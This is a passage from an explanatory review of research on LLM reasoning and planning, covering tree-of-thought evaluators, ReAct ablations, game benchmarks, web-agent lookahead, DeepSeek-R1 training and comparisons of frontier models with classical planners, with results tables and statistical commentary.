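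| CSQA (common sense) | 99% | 6% | 90% | 91% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 91% | 46% | 71% | 55% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 99% | 3% | 68% | 67% |
| TheoremQA (university level) | 95% | 23% | 55% | 44% |

On school mathematics, 94% of GPT-4's judgments were accurate, but mostly because 93% of the answers it judged were correct. It caught only about one in six wrong answers. A search needs an evaluator mainly to reject bad branches, and GPT-4 approved most of the wrong answers in every set.

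GPT-4's judgements also got noisier as the problems got harder, so the evaluator was least reliable on the problems where search could help most. Letting GPT-4 reason before it judged barely helped, raising its accuracy from 78.8% to 79.4% in a test on 80 questions.

Judging a few leftover numbers in the Game of 24 is much easier, which is probably why even GPT-3.5 did it well enough. Good judgements in that game are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge in other tasks.

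In experiments by Chen and colleagues, self-correction lowered CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on mathematics problems to 10.2%, from 39.4% when the model wrote a single program. When it had to revise its own Python programs, the model often copied them and added explanations in English. The resulting texts no longer ran as programs, but the model gave them higher scores when judging, perhaps because they shared words with the question. The researchers connect this with earlier studies of self-correction, including work by Stechly and by Valmeekam in 2023.

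### What an outside checker changes

To fix that failure, Chen and colleagues ran the program before using the judge's score and gave it zero if it crashed. They also showed the judge the program's output. With both changes, iterative correction on the mathematics problems recovered from 10.2% to 42.2%.

On database queries, the change raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge from 67% to 90% on Spider and from 64% to 89% on Bird. Before the change, CodeLlama-13B had preferred a query that didn't run in half of the 50 errors the researchers inspected on Bird. On mathematics, GPT-3.5 gained only four points, since a Python program can run without error and still solve the wrong problem.

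Here is what happened to the final answers on Spider. Writing one query with no judge at all scored 62.3%.

| Judge | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with the program's output | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

With GPT-3.5 alone as the judge, all three methods did worse than using no judge. Adding the outside check made judging worthwhile, but it helped the simple method as much as the tree. Only a perfect judge gave the tree a clear advantage, of five points.

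The researchers also looked at 28 Spider questions that, with their best judge, re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the judge had rated a wrong query higher. In the other 11, the search had stopped before it found a correct one. A better judge would fix the first group, but fixing the second would take more searching, which would make a slow method slower.

Even a partial outside check can be useful. Running a query shows only that it is legal, just as checking preconditions shows only that a move in Blocksworld is legal. But this removes a class of bad branches with very little computation, and it made the tree search on Bird about a third faster with GPT-3.5 as the judge. A full check is better. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion, the self-criticism method, clearly beat self-consistency when a perfect judge determined when it stopped. With GPT-4 as the judge,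 Reflexion did only slightly better than with a random judge.

### Tasks with an easy next step

A good evaluator doesn't help if the problem doesn't need a search. Kang and colleagues tried to predict from the task whether it does, using six tasks and an idea from learning theory called description length. This is the number of bits needed to write down what a model has to learn. A shorter description generally means the model can learn from fewer examples.

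The argument for breaking a problem into steps is that it leaves the model less to learn, and this applies to both chains and trees. Suppose the model had to learn each answer from a lookup table. If a question contains four numbers with 100 possible values each, a table of direct answers needs 100⁴ = 100 million rows. A chain of three steps, each combining two numbers, needs only 3 × 100² = 30,000 rows.

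A chain also needs a policy, a way of choosing the next step. In 49 of the 50 school mathematics problems that the researchers inspected, a simple rule was enough: find an equation with one unknown, solve it and repeat. The Game of 24 has no known rule of this kind. Tree search can work without one because it explores several steps and evaluates where they lead.

These are GPT-4's results, as percentages. "Smaller steps" means a tree in which the model proposes each move in stages.

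| Task | Direct | Chain | Vote over chains | Tree | Tree with smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.2 | 94.1 | | 96.0 | |
| Questions that combine facts (F1) | 62.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.4 | |
| Largest sum without neighbours | 42.0 | 75.1 | | | |
| Flights between mid-sized cities | | 70.5 | 71.1 | 79.5 | |
| Game of 24 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 58 | 86 |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 35.7 | 36.7 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 72.6 |

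The first two rows fit the prediction. The next step was easy to find, and the tree scored a point or two higher than the chain. On mathematics, a vote over chains did better than the tree for the same number of tokens. In the third task, the model had to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. The researchers didn't run a tree on it, since a short standard procedure solves it. The score on that task depended on how fully the examples showed the working. A chain that stated every value before using it scored 75%, compared with 49% for one that left some values implicit.

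A tree can also beat a chain by reducing what the model needs to know, as in the flight task. To write a route directly, a model needs to know which city to fly to next for every pair of cities, about 45,000 pairs for the 212 cities in the data. For the tree, a conventional program ran the search without an evaluator and asked the model only which cities had direct flights from the current one. The tree's advantage over the chain was nine points for mid-sized cities but only about four for large ones, whose connections GPT-4 presumably knew better.

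Blocksworld follows this pattern less closely. The plain tree scored ten points below direct prompting because GPT-4 kept proposing illegal moves and the search built on them. When the prompt made GPT-4 state which preconditions held before proposing a move, the tree's score nearly tripled. The improved tree's lead over a vote across 100 chains shrank as problems got longer, from 93% against 66% on two-step problems to 49% against 45% on six-step problems.

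Kang and colleagues classify Blocksworld as hard because finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. But finding a valid plan of any length is easy. A chain could take every tower apart and then build the required ones, and each step would be simple. Whether a task needs a tree therefore depends on what counts as a solution and whether the prompt supplies a good procedure.

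The structure of the problem also seems to matter more than the lack of examples. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,200 Game of 24 solutions, and it solved none of the test puzzles, with or without written steps. On the flight task, they fine-tuned the same model on full written searches, including dead ends, and it found 94% of routes between mid-sized cities. When they instead trained it on a similar number of flights taken only from finished routes, it found 82%.

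### Branching only where it helps

Most problems have both easy and hard steps, and a tree that branches at every step wastes much of its computation on the easy ones. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each branching. If the next step looks routine, the program takes it without branching, as in a chain, and otherwise it branches.

Li tested two ways to decide whether to branch. One asks a model directly whether the step needs alternatives. The other samples several next steps and doesn't branch if at least half of them agree. Direct questioning was more dependable. These are its results with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 100 problems from each of two sets, of which Math500 is the harder.

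| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K time | Math500 accuracy | Math500 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 96% | 1.0 hours | 79% | 1.6 hours |
| Full tree | 98% | 2.3 hours | 87% | 21.0 hours |
| Tree that branches when needed | 97% | 0.5 hours | 86% | 4.6 hours |

On Math500 the selective tree kept nearly all of the full tree's eight-point gain in less than a quarter of the time. On GSM8K the full tree gained hardly anything. The selective tree was even faster than the chain there, but branching can't explain that. The selective tree wrote about a third as many tokens, so its prompt probably led to shorter solutions.

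Selective branching works poorly when a weak model decides when to branch. When the small model Llama 3 8B did everything, including making this decision, selective branching lowered its accuracy on Math500 from 39% to 27%, below the 34% it got from a single chain. Accuracy was 36% when Qwen3-32B made the decision instead.

Agreement between samples was a poor guide to planning. Li ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten Blocksworld problems with RAP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The full search solved five problems for $8.86, and direct questioning solved four for $6.97. The agreement test solved two for $1.67, no more than a method that doesn't branch, which cost $0.55. Ten problems are too few to rank the methods, but a plausible reason for the low score is that the model kept suggesting the same move, so the program didn't branch, even though the repeated move could be wrong.

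A second way to save computation is to drop branches that offer nothing new. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, borrowed this idea from classical planning. There, a state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true in it and were never all true together before. If block A is on block B for the first time, the novelty is 1. If A has been on B before and C has been on the table before, but never both at once until now, the novelty is at most 2. A planner can discard every state whose novelty is above some limit. The researchers calculated that such a rule could remove 88% of the states in the Game of 24 on average without losing the solution.

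Their tree of thoughts used Qwen3 14B with a depth-first search on 50 problems per domain. They asked the model to judge, yes or no, whether a new state was novel compared with the earlier ones. In its "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length before each reply.

| Domain, with thinking on | Solved without pruning | Tokens per problem | Solved with pruning | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
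| Blocksworld | 47 of 50 | 330,000 | 42 of 50 | 18,000 |
| Logistics | 47 of 50 | 69,000 | 48 of 50 | 9,000 |
| Competition mathematics | 38 of 50 | 9,000 | 42 of 50 | 10,000 |

Hamm and Ajanovic describe savings of up to 20 times for the same performance. The largest saving in the table is about 18 times, on Blocksworld, but with five fewer solutions. Logistics is the better result, with an eightfold saving and no lost solutions. On mathematics, the extra questions about novelty used as many tokens as the pruning saved. With thinking off, the model solved only seven of the Blocksworld problems even without pruning, and pruning could not help a search with such poor proposals.

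The model was also checking for duplicates, which is simpler than measuring novelty. In a separate test with thinking on, it made the right decision for all 50 states when most of those to be discarded were exact duplicates. When the states were not duplicates but the classical definition still required discarding them, it got at most one in 50 right. In Blocksworld and Logistics, a program that tracks the state can detect duplicates without any model calls.

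## Do the same methods help in games and interactive tasks?

A tree search in the Game of 24 can abandon a bad step and start again from the original four numbers, losing only the computation it spent. In a board game, the opponent responds to each move and the player can't take it back. On a shopping site, an agent (a model connected to a program that carries out its actions) may be unable to cancel an order it has placed.

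*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tree of thoughts as a search over the model's internal states, whereas an interactive task has a shared external state. If a program can copy or reset the environment, as with a game simulator or a test website, an agent can look ahead by trying out real moves. Otherwise, the model has to predict where each move would lead, including the opponent's replies, and its errors accumulate. Many agents don't look ahead and choose each action from the current situation alone.

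### Ten games against an opponent

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting methods in ten games. Four have no hidden information or chance: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a small board) and Nim, in which players take matches from piles. The other six are Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, the dice game Pig, a blind auction, a negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

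The models chose their moves with a direct prompt, a chain of thought, self-consistency over five chains, or a tree of thoughts. In the tree, the model proposed three thoughts and voted on them, then proposed three moves and voted again.

The branches of this tree are different thoughts about the current position. The program never plays a move out to see how the opponent might answer, so it doesn't look ahead as a chess program does. The low sampling temperature may also have limited self-consistency, because it tends to make the five chains similar.

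Each pair of players met in 50 matches, and each side moved first in 25. The score is the normalised relative advantage, or NRA. If s(A, m) is what player A earns in match m, then

NRA = (Σ s(A, m) − Σ s(B, m)) / (Σ s(A, m) + Σ s(B, m))

In games with a winner and a loser, a win earns 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If A wins 30 matches, draws 10 and loses 10, A earns 35 points and B earns 15, so A's NRA is (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4. NRA ranges from −1, when A loses every match, to 1, when A wins every match, and equal players score 0.

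One opponent was a conventional program that used Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 simulations. In the four games without chance or hidden information, every model had an NRA of about −1 against it with every prompting method. Two perfect players always draw at Tic-Tac-Toe, for an NRA of 0, so the models were losing matches that a careful person could have drawn. These results can't be used to rank the prompting methods, because all of them scored near the minimum.

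The models scored close to 0 against the conventional players in most of the other games, but again scored near −1 in Liar's Dice. GPT-4 did better than the search program at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues call the models competitive in games of chance, but luck also brings the scores of unequal players closer to 0.

Matches between language models are more useful for comparing prompts. In these results, averaged over the games, the opponent always used the direct prompt:

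| Player | Opponent | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-70b | GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | GPT-4 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-70b | GPT-4 | −0.10 | −0.23 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that powerful models can benefit from chains of thought while ordinary models do worse with them. The evidence that powerful models benefit is weak. If two equal players meet 50 times in a win-or-lose game, the NRA has a standard error of about 0.14. Averaging over ten such games reduces this to about 0.045, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.06. By this rough measure, the gains of 0.02 and 0.03 could easily be due to chance, and so could CodeLlama's loss of 0.08. Only Llama-2's loss of 0.13 reaches about two standard errors.

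The small gain for GPT-3.5 also depended on the wording. Five other chain-of-thought instructions all did worse than the direct prompt. Against an opponent that moved at random, the only model that improved substantially with chains of thought was Mistral-7b-Orca, one of the smallest, which doesn't fit a simple division between strong and weak models. Duan and colleagues show the tree-of-thoughts results only in charts and say only that the method does not always help.

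### Good plans, bad moves

To see what went wrong, the researchers read through 157 turns that GPT-4 had played with chains of thought against the conventional players. In 45% of the errors, GPT-4 had a reasonable plan but made a move that didn't fit it. In 33%, it missed an immediate win or loss. Overconfidence accounted for 16%, and misreading the board and miscalculating for 10% each. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so some errors apparently fell into two categories.)

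An example from Nim shows that a chain of thought can contain the right method and still lead to a bad move. The piles held 3, 5 and 7 matches. The model correctly stated that it should make the XOR of the piles zero, meaning that each column should contain an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary. It then gave the current XOR as 4 instead of 1, and took four matches from the pile of five. Taking one match from any pile would have been correct.

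A mistake like this affects the move because the model conditions on it. The direct prompt asks for a move straight after the list of legal ones, whereas with a chain of thought the model first writes a paragraph of claims about the board, any of which can be false. This explanation is plausible, but Duan and colleagues didn't test it, since they don't report a matching error count for the direct prompt.

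Their figures on illegal moves offer some support. They discarded any match with an illegal move and kept playing until they had 50 valid ones. In Breakthrough, 89% of CodeLlama's matches were valid with the direct prompt and 58% with chains of thought. For Llama-2-70b, the share fell from 100% to 64%. Both models would have scored even lower with chains of thought if matches with illegal moves had counted as losses instead of being discarded.

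### ReAct and the value of thinking between actions

A household task can take dozens of actions, and the agent learns about the rooms only by moving through them. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and others introduced ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a popular way of prompting a model for such tasks. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of a household, a model might write "go to cabinet 1" and get back a list of what is there. ReAct also lets it write a line that begins with "think". The simulator returns "OK" and nothing in the house changes, but the thought stays in the prompt for later steps. The prompt includes two solved examples that show the model how to alternate thoughts and actions.

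Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, changed one part of this prompt at a time. They tested the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 AlfWorld tasks and the more expensive GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
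| Actions only | 70.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 44.0 |
| ReAct | 26.7 | 56.6 | 27.6 | 50.7 |
| All thoughts at the start | 40.0 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 61.9 |
| Thoughts with no information about the task | 36.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |
| ReAct, with synonyms for objects and places | 10.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 | 47.6 |
| ReAct, both examples from another kind of task | 3.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

GPT-4 solved 42 of 60 AlfWorld tasks when the examples contained only actions, but 16 when they also contained thoughts. Adding thoughts raised Claude's score from 26 to 34. Three of the four models did better with all the thoughts at the start than with thoughts spread among the actions. Putting the thoughts first is possible in AlfWorld because the house doesn't change by itself. In a game, nobody could write the later thoughts before seeing the opponent's moves.

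Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success. This holds for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did slightly better with empty thoughts such as "take a deep breath" than with real ones, but not for Claude, whose score fell from 56.6% to 30% with empty thoughts.

The evidence that ReAct needs closely matching examples is much stronger. With two examples from another kind of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Missing commands may explain part of this, since an example of putting an object down doesn't show how to heat one. But GPT-3.5 Instruct also did poorly when the examples covered everything the task required. Its success rate at placing one object fell from 18% to zero when the examples were about heating food, even though heating food also involves picking something up and putting it in a microwave. With examples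 of placing one object, it solved 9% of tasks that asked for two, compared with 52% when the examples matched.

Here too, thoughts and actions often did not match. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 80%. Many thoughts simply listed every place where the object might be. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives a limit of 100 tokens per output, taken from the original ReAct experiments. A long list could easily reach that limit.

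Some of the other results suggest problems with the test. GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, solved no AlfWorld tasks with any of the prompts, probably more because of a format mismatch than because it couldn't do them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, no model scored above 8% with any prompt, although the original ReAct paper reported 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that their randomly chosen tasks resembled the prompt examples less than the ReAct paper's tasks did. The WebShop scores are too low to show which prompt is best.

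### Planning every few steps

An agent can also write a plan and keep it for several actions. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat this as a question of costs and benefits. If V is the reward an agent can expect from here on, it should make a new plan only when

E[V(new plan)] − V(old plan) > cost of planning

Replanning uses tokens and time, and it can cause instability, which is the harm done when an agent keeps changing plans. The benefit of replanning tends to grow as the old plan goes out of date, and it can rise sharply after a surprise such as an unexpected move by an opponent.

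They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. Llama-3.3-70B played 100 games with each prompt:

| When the model planned | Score (0 to 1) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step, as ReAct-style prompts encourage, used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and scored almost the same. Planning every four steps scored somewhat better than either. In a second environment, where agents had to navigate a partly visible network, the agent that planned at every step most often returned to the place it had just left. This fits the idea that too much planning makes an agent indecisive.

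Paglieri and colleagues describe planning at a moderate frequency as best across models and environments, but the pattern varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network when it planned once at the start or not at all. It did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because of the prompt format rather than planning itself, as it confused the tag that marks a plan with the tags it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

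Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better, and the 8B model scored 0.387 with 1,714 tokens after fine-tuning on games that included plans, followed by reinforcement learning. A version trained the same way without plans scored 0.298. With reinforcement learning alone, the planning version scored 0.210 and the version that never planned scored 0.274.

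### Looking ahead on the web

Researchers can compare real and imagined lookahead on the same web tasks. VisualWebArena is a set of test websites that a program can reset, so a tree search can try a series of clicks, restore the site and replay the clicks that lead back to an earlier page. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared this search with a method in which GPT-4o predicts how each possible action would change the page. GPT-4o then rates each predicted outcome as complete, on track or wrong, and the agent carries out only the action with the best average rating.

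| GPT-4o on VisualWebArena | Tasks solved | Actions per shopping task | Seconds per shopping task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| Tree search on the test sites | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |
| Predicted outcomes | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |

Both kinds of lookahead, prediction and tree search, helped. Their results differed by only about six of 233 tasks, and prediction took less than a quarter of the time. On live websites, prediction raised GPT-4o's success rate from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 tasks and from 20.2% to 25% on another of 104. The researchers could not run tree search on these sites because nobody can reset them.

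The method depends on good predictions. When Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model, predicted the outcomes, the agent solved 17.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, no better than it did without lookahead. Gu and colleagues also found that looking one action ahead worked best, so the search is very shallow.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) searches the real site but treats irreversible actions separately. It distinguishes safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones that change stored data, such as submitting a form, and tries the safe ones first. The program flags most buttons as possibly destructive before clicking them, then checks the network traffic to see whether the click sent a request that normally changes data. If it did, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page. To go back after safe actions,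 it replays the steps in a second browser tab and abandons the attempt if the page no longer matches the earlier one.

With GPT-4o, this program solved 54.6% of tasks on WebArena, a related set of test websites. The program also filters out invalid actions and merges duplicates, so the score doesn't measure the effect of tree search alone. Gu and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for computation, because they didn't let the agent without lookahead use the same amount on repeated attempts. Repeated attempts would be risky on a live website, though, because a failed attempt may already have placed an order.

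## Does the prompting method still matter for models trained to reason?

In AlfWorld and Crafter, the prompt determined whether a model wrote down its thoughts before it acted. A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Even when an evaluator asks only for the answer, the model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

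### How training produces the chain

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. They put each problem into a short template with instructions to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. A program rewarded correct final answers, code that passed test cases, and correct use of the tags, but did not grade the reasoning.

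The model wrote 16 answers to every question, and the training procedure compared them with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

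Training doesn't directly reward length or self-checking, but if answers that recheck a doubtful step are right more often, it makes rechecking more likely. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one published answer, it tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes "wait" three times and starts again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as typical signs of this behaviour.

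Reinforcement learning may have mostly selected and strengthened habits that the underlying model already had. Guo and colleagues write that this model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and that some web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI models.

Reasoning models make it harder for evaluators to choose a baseline. Studies of chain-of-thought prompting compared it with a prompt that asked for the answer alone. Given that answer-only prompt, a reasoning model shows the user a shorter response but may still reason before answering. A better baseline is the same model with its reasoning switched off, or a closely related model that wasn't trained to reason.

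*The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by researchers at Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. Each pair had equal token budgets, and a problem counted as solved if any sample was correct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models. They fell behind on AIME 2024 and further behind on AIME 2025. On puzzles whose size the researchers could vary, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models at small sizes and lost to them at medium sizes, and both kinds failed at large sizes.

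At medium sizes, then, a chain of thought from a model trained to reason helps more than using the same number of tokens on extra tries. The AIME results are harder to interpret. The 2025 problems might need more reasoning, or the models might have seen fewer of them in training. The researchers point out that people did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which counts against the first explanation.

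### 360 competition tasks and one prompt

The planning failures of 2023 and 2024 involved Blocksworld problems that a conventional planner solves easily. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025, since updated with newer models) uses much harder problems. It has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's usual set.

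Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted as a solution. The three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, random strings replaced the names of all actions, predicates and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
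|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, the winner of the competition's track for plans of any length, by 11 tasks. GPT-5 matched LAMA, the planner that earlier studies of language models most often used for comparison. The newest model tested is from early 2026, so the scores probably understate what models can do at the end of that year.

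All the models got the same prompt. It describes the model as a highly skilled professor of AI planning, names the domain, and gives the PDDL for both the domain and the task. It includes two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, with plans but no reasoning. It then requests only the plan and adds a checklist: follow the format of the examples, put tags around the plan, use only actions that exist in the domain, and make sure that every action is applicable and the last one reaches a goal state.

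In the older vocabulary, this is direct prompting with two examples. The prompt contains no algorithm and no request to think step by step, and no outside program ran a search. Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasoned at length, reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens on some tasks. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had needed to write that procedure into the examples they gave GPT-4, and even then it helped only on an easy class of problems.

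The same prompt put GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, at a disadvantage. The prompt asked for only the plan, so GPT-4.1 had to choose its first action without working through the problem, while GPT-5 could reason first. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the increase from 20 tasks solved by GPT-4.1 to 205 by GPT-5 mainly to GPT-5's training for reasoning. They are probably right, since chain-of-thought prompts had helped GPT-4 little on much smaller problems. But the comparison changes both the model and whether it can reason before answering. Testing GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt would have separated the two effects.

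Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu also depends on the choice of domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 23 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 30 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 25 | 21 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 33 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 22 |
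| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 16 | 31 |

Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. The word "rival" in the paper's title is therefore fair, and "outperform", which Corrêa and colleagues also use, is accurate for this set of domains. The planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

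GPT-4 solved very few Blocksworld problems once the names were changed, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of 245 tasks when they were disguised. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised the domain from its structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban from a grid with things to push. It did this for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport but never for the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it never recognised, but it lost seven in each group.

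The other models still depended more on names. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and DeepSeek-R1 solved two fifths fewer. Some of the smaller changes are noise from single attempts. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones.

### Do reasoning models search?

A chain that says "wait" and returns to an earlier point looks like the depth-first search of a tree of thoughts, with the model in the place of the outside program. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give a reason to expect something of the kind. Textbook solutions leave out the failed attempts that came before them. If z₁ to z_K are those attempts, s₁ to sₙ the steps of the published solution and a the answer to question q, the real process is

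q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

Ordinary chains of thought imitate only the written solution to a problem. Xiang and colleagues call the exploration that comes before it a meta chain of thought. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution is only a few sentences long, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. The solution starts with the choice of a particular line, and nobody could see why without having already explored the problem.

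To see whether reasoning models write such explorations, they read the chains that several models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, produced for one mathematics problem. They compared these with records of real tree searches they had run on the same problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 chain jumped between lines of thought, returned to the same points and repeated itself, much like the record of a Monte Carlo tree search. R1's chain contained more self-checks and moved more smoothly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to finish or abandon a whole attempt and start over, which is closer to drawing several chains than to branching at individual steps.

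Xiang and colleagues suggest that developers included written-out searches in the training data, at least for o1, but they do not claim that the models run a tree search when they answer. R1-Zero learned to reconsider its steps from rewards for correct answers, so such data isn't necessary for that behavior. A resemblance to tree search on one problem is also weak evidence of systematic search, since reconsidering a step doesn't require one.

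Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, asked whether the search-like text affects the decision. (This is not the Chen who measured how accurate an evaluator has to be.) They had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a piece can go on any empty square. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 turned each chain into a tree of the moves the model had considered. The researchers compared 140 of these trees with trees they had made by hand. Three quarters matched exactly, and most of the others were off by one move.

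The trees were shallow, reaching an average of 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but it did so by fitting a model to their moves, not by examining written reasoning, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

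They then tested which rule best predicted the move that a model chose. Every rule used the same formula h to score a board, based on features such as two or three pieces in a row, but the rules used the tree differently. Take two candidate moves with invented scores:

| Candidate | Score of the board right after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

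A full-tree rule assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so it values A at −4 and B at 2 and prefers B. A myopic rule looks only at the board right after the move and prefers A. A third rule mixes the two:

V = (1 − γ) × (score right after the move) + γ × (value of the opponent's best reply)

Here A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so B is preferred once γ is above 0.25. When the researchers fitted γ to the real moves, it was near zero for every model they analysed. The myopic rule also predicted each model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

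Chen and colleagues also cut passages from the reasoning chains of three models and had each model choose again, because a good fit doesn't prove that the deeper text has no effect on the choice.

| Text removed | Moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
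| As in the second row, but with the immediate analysis of the chosen move put back | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |
| As in the fourth row, but with the deeper analysis also put back | 3.7%, 2.1% and 2.4% |

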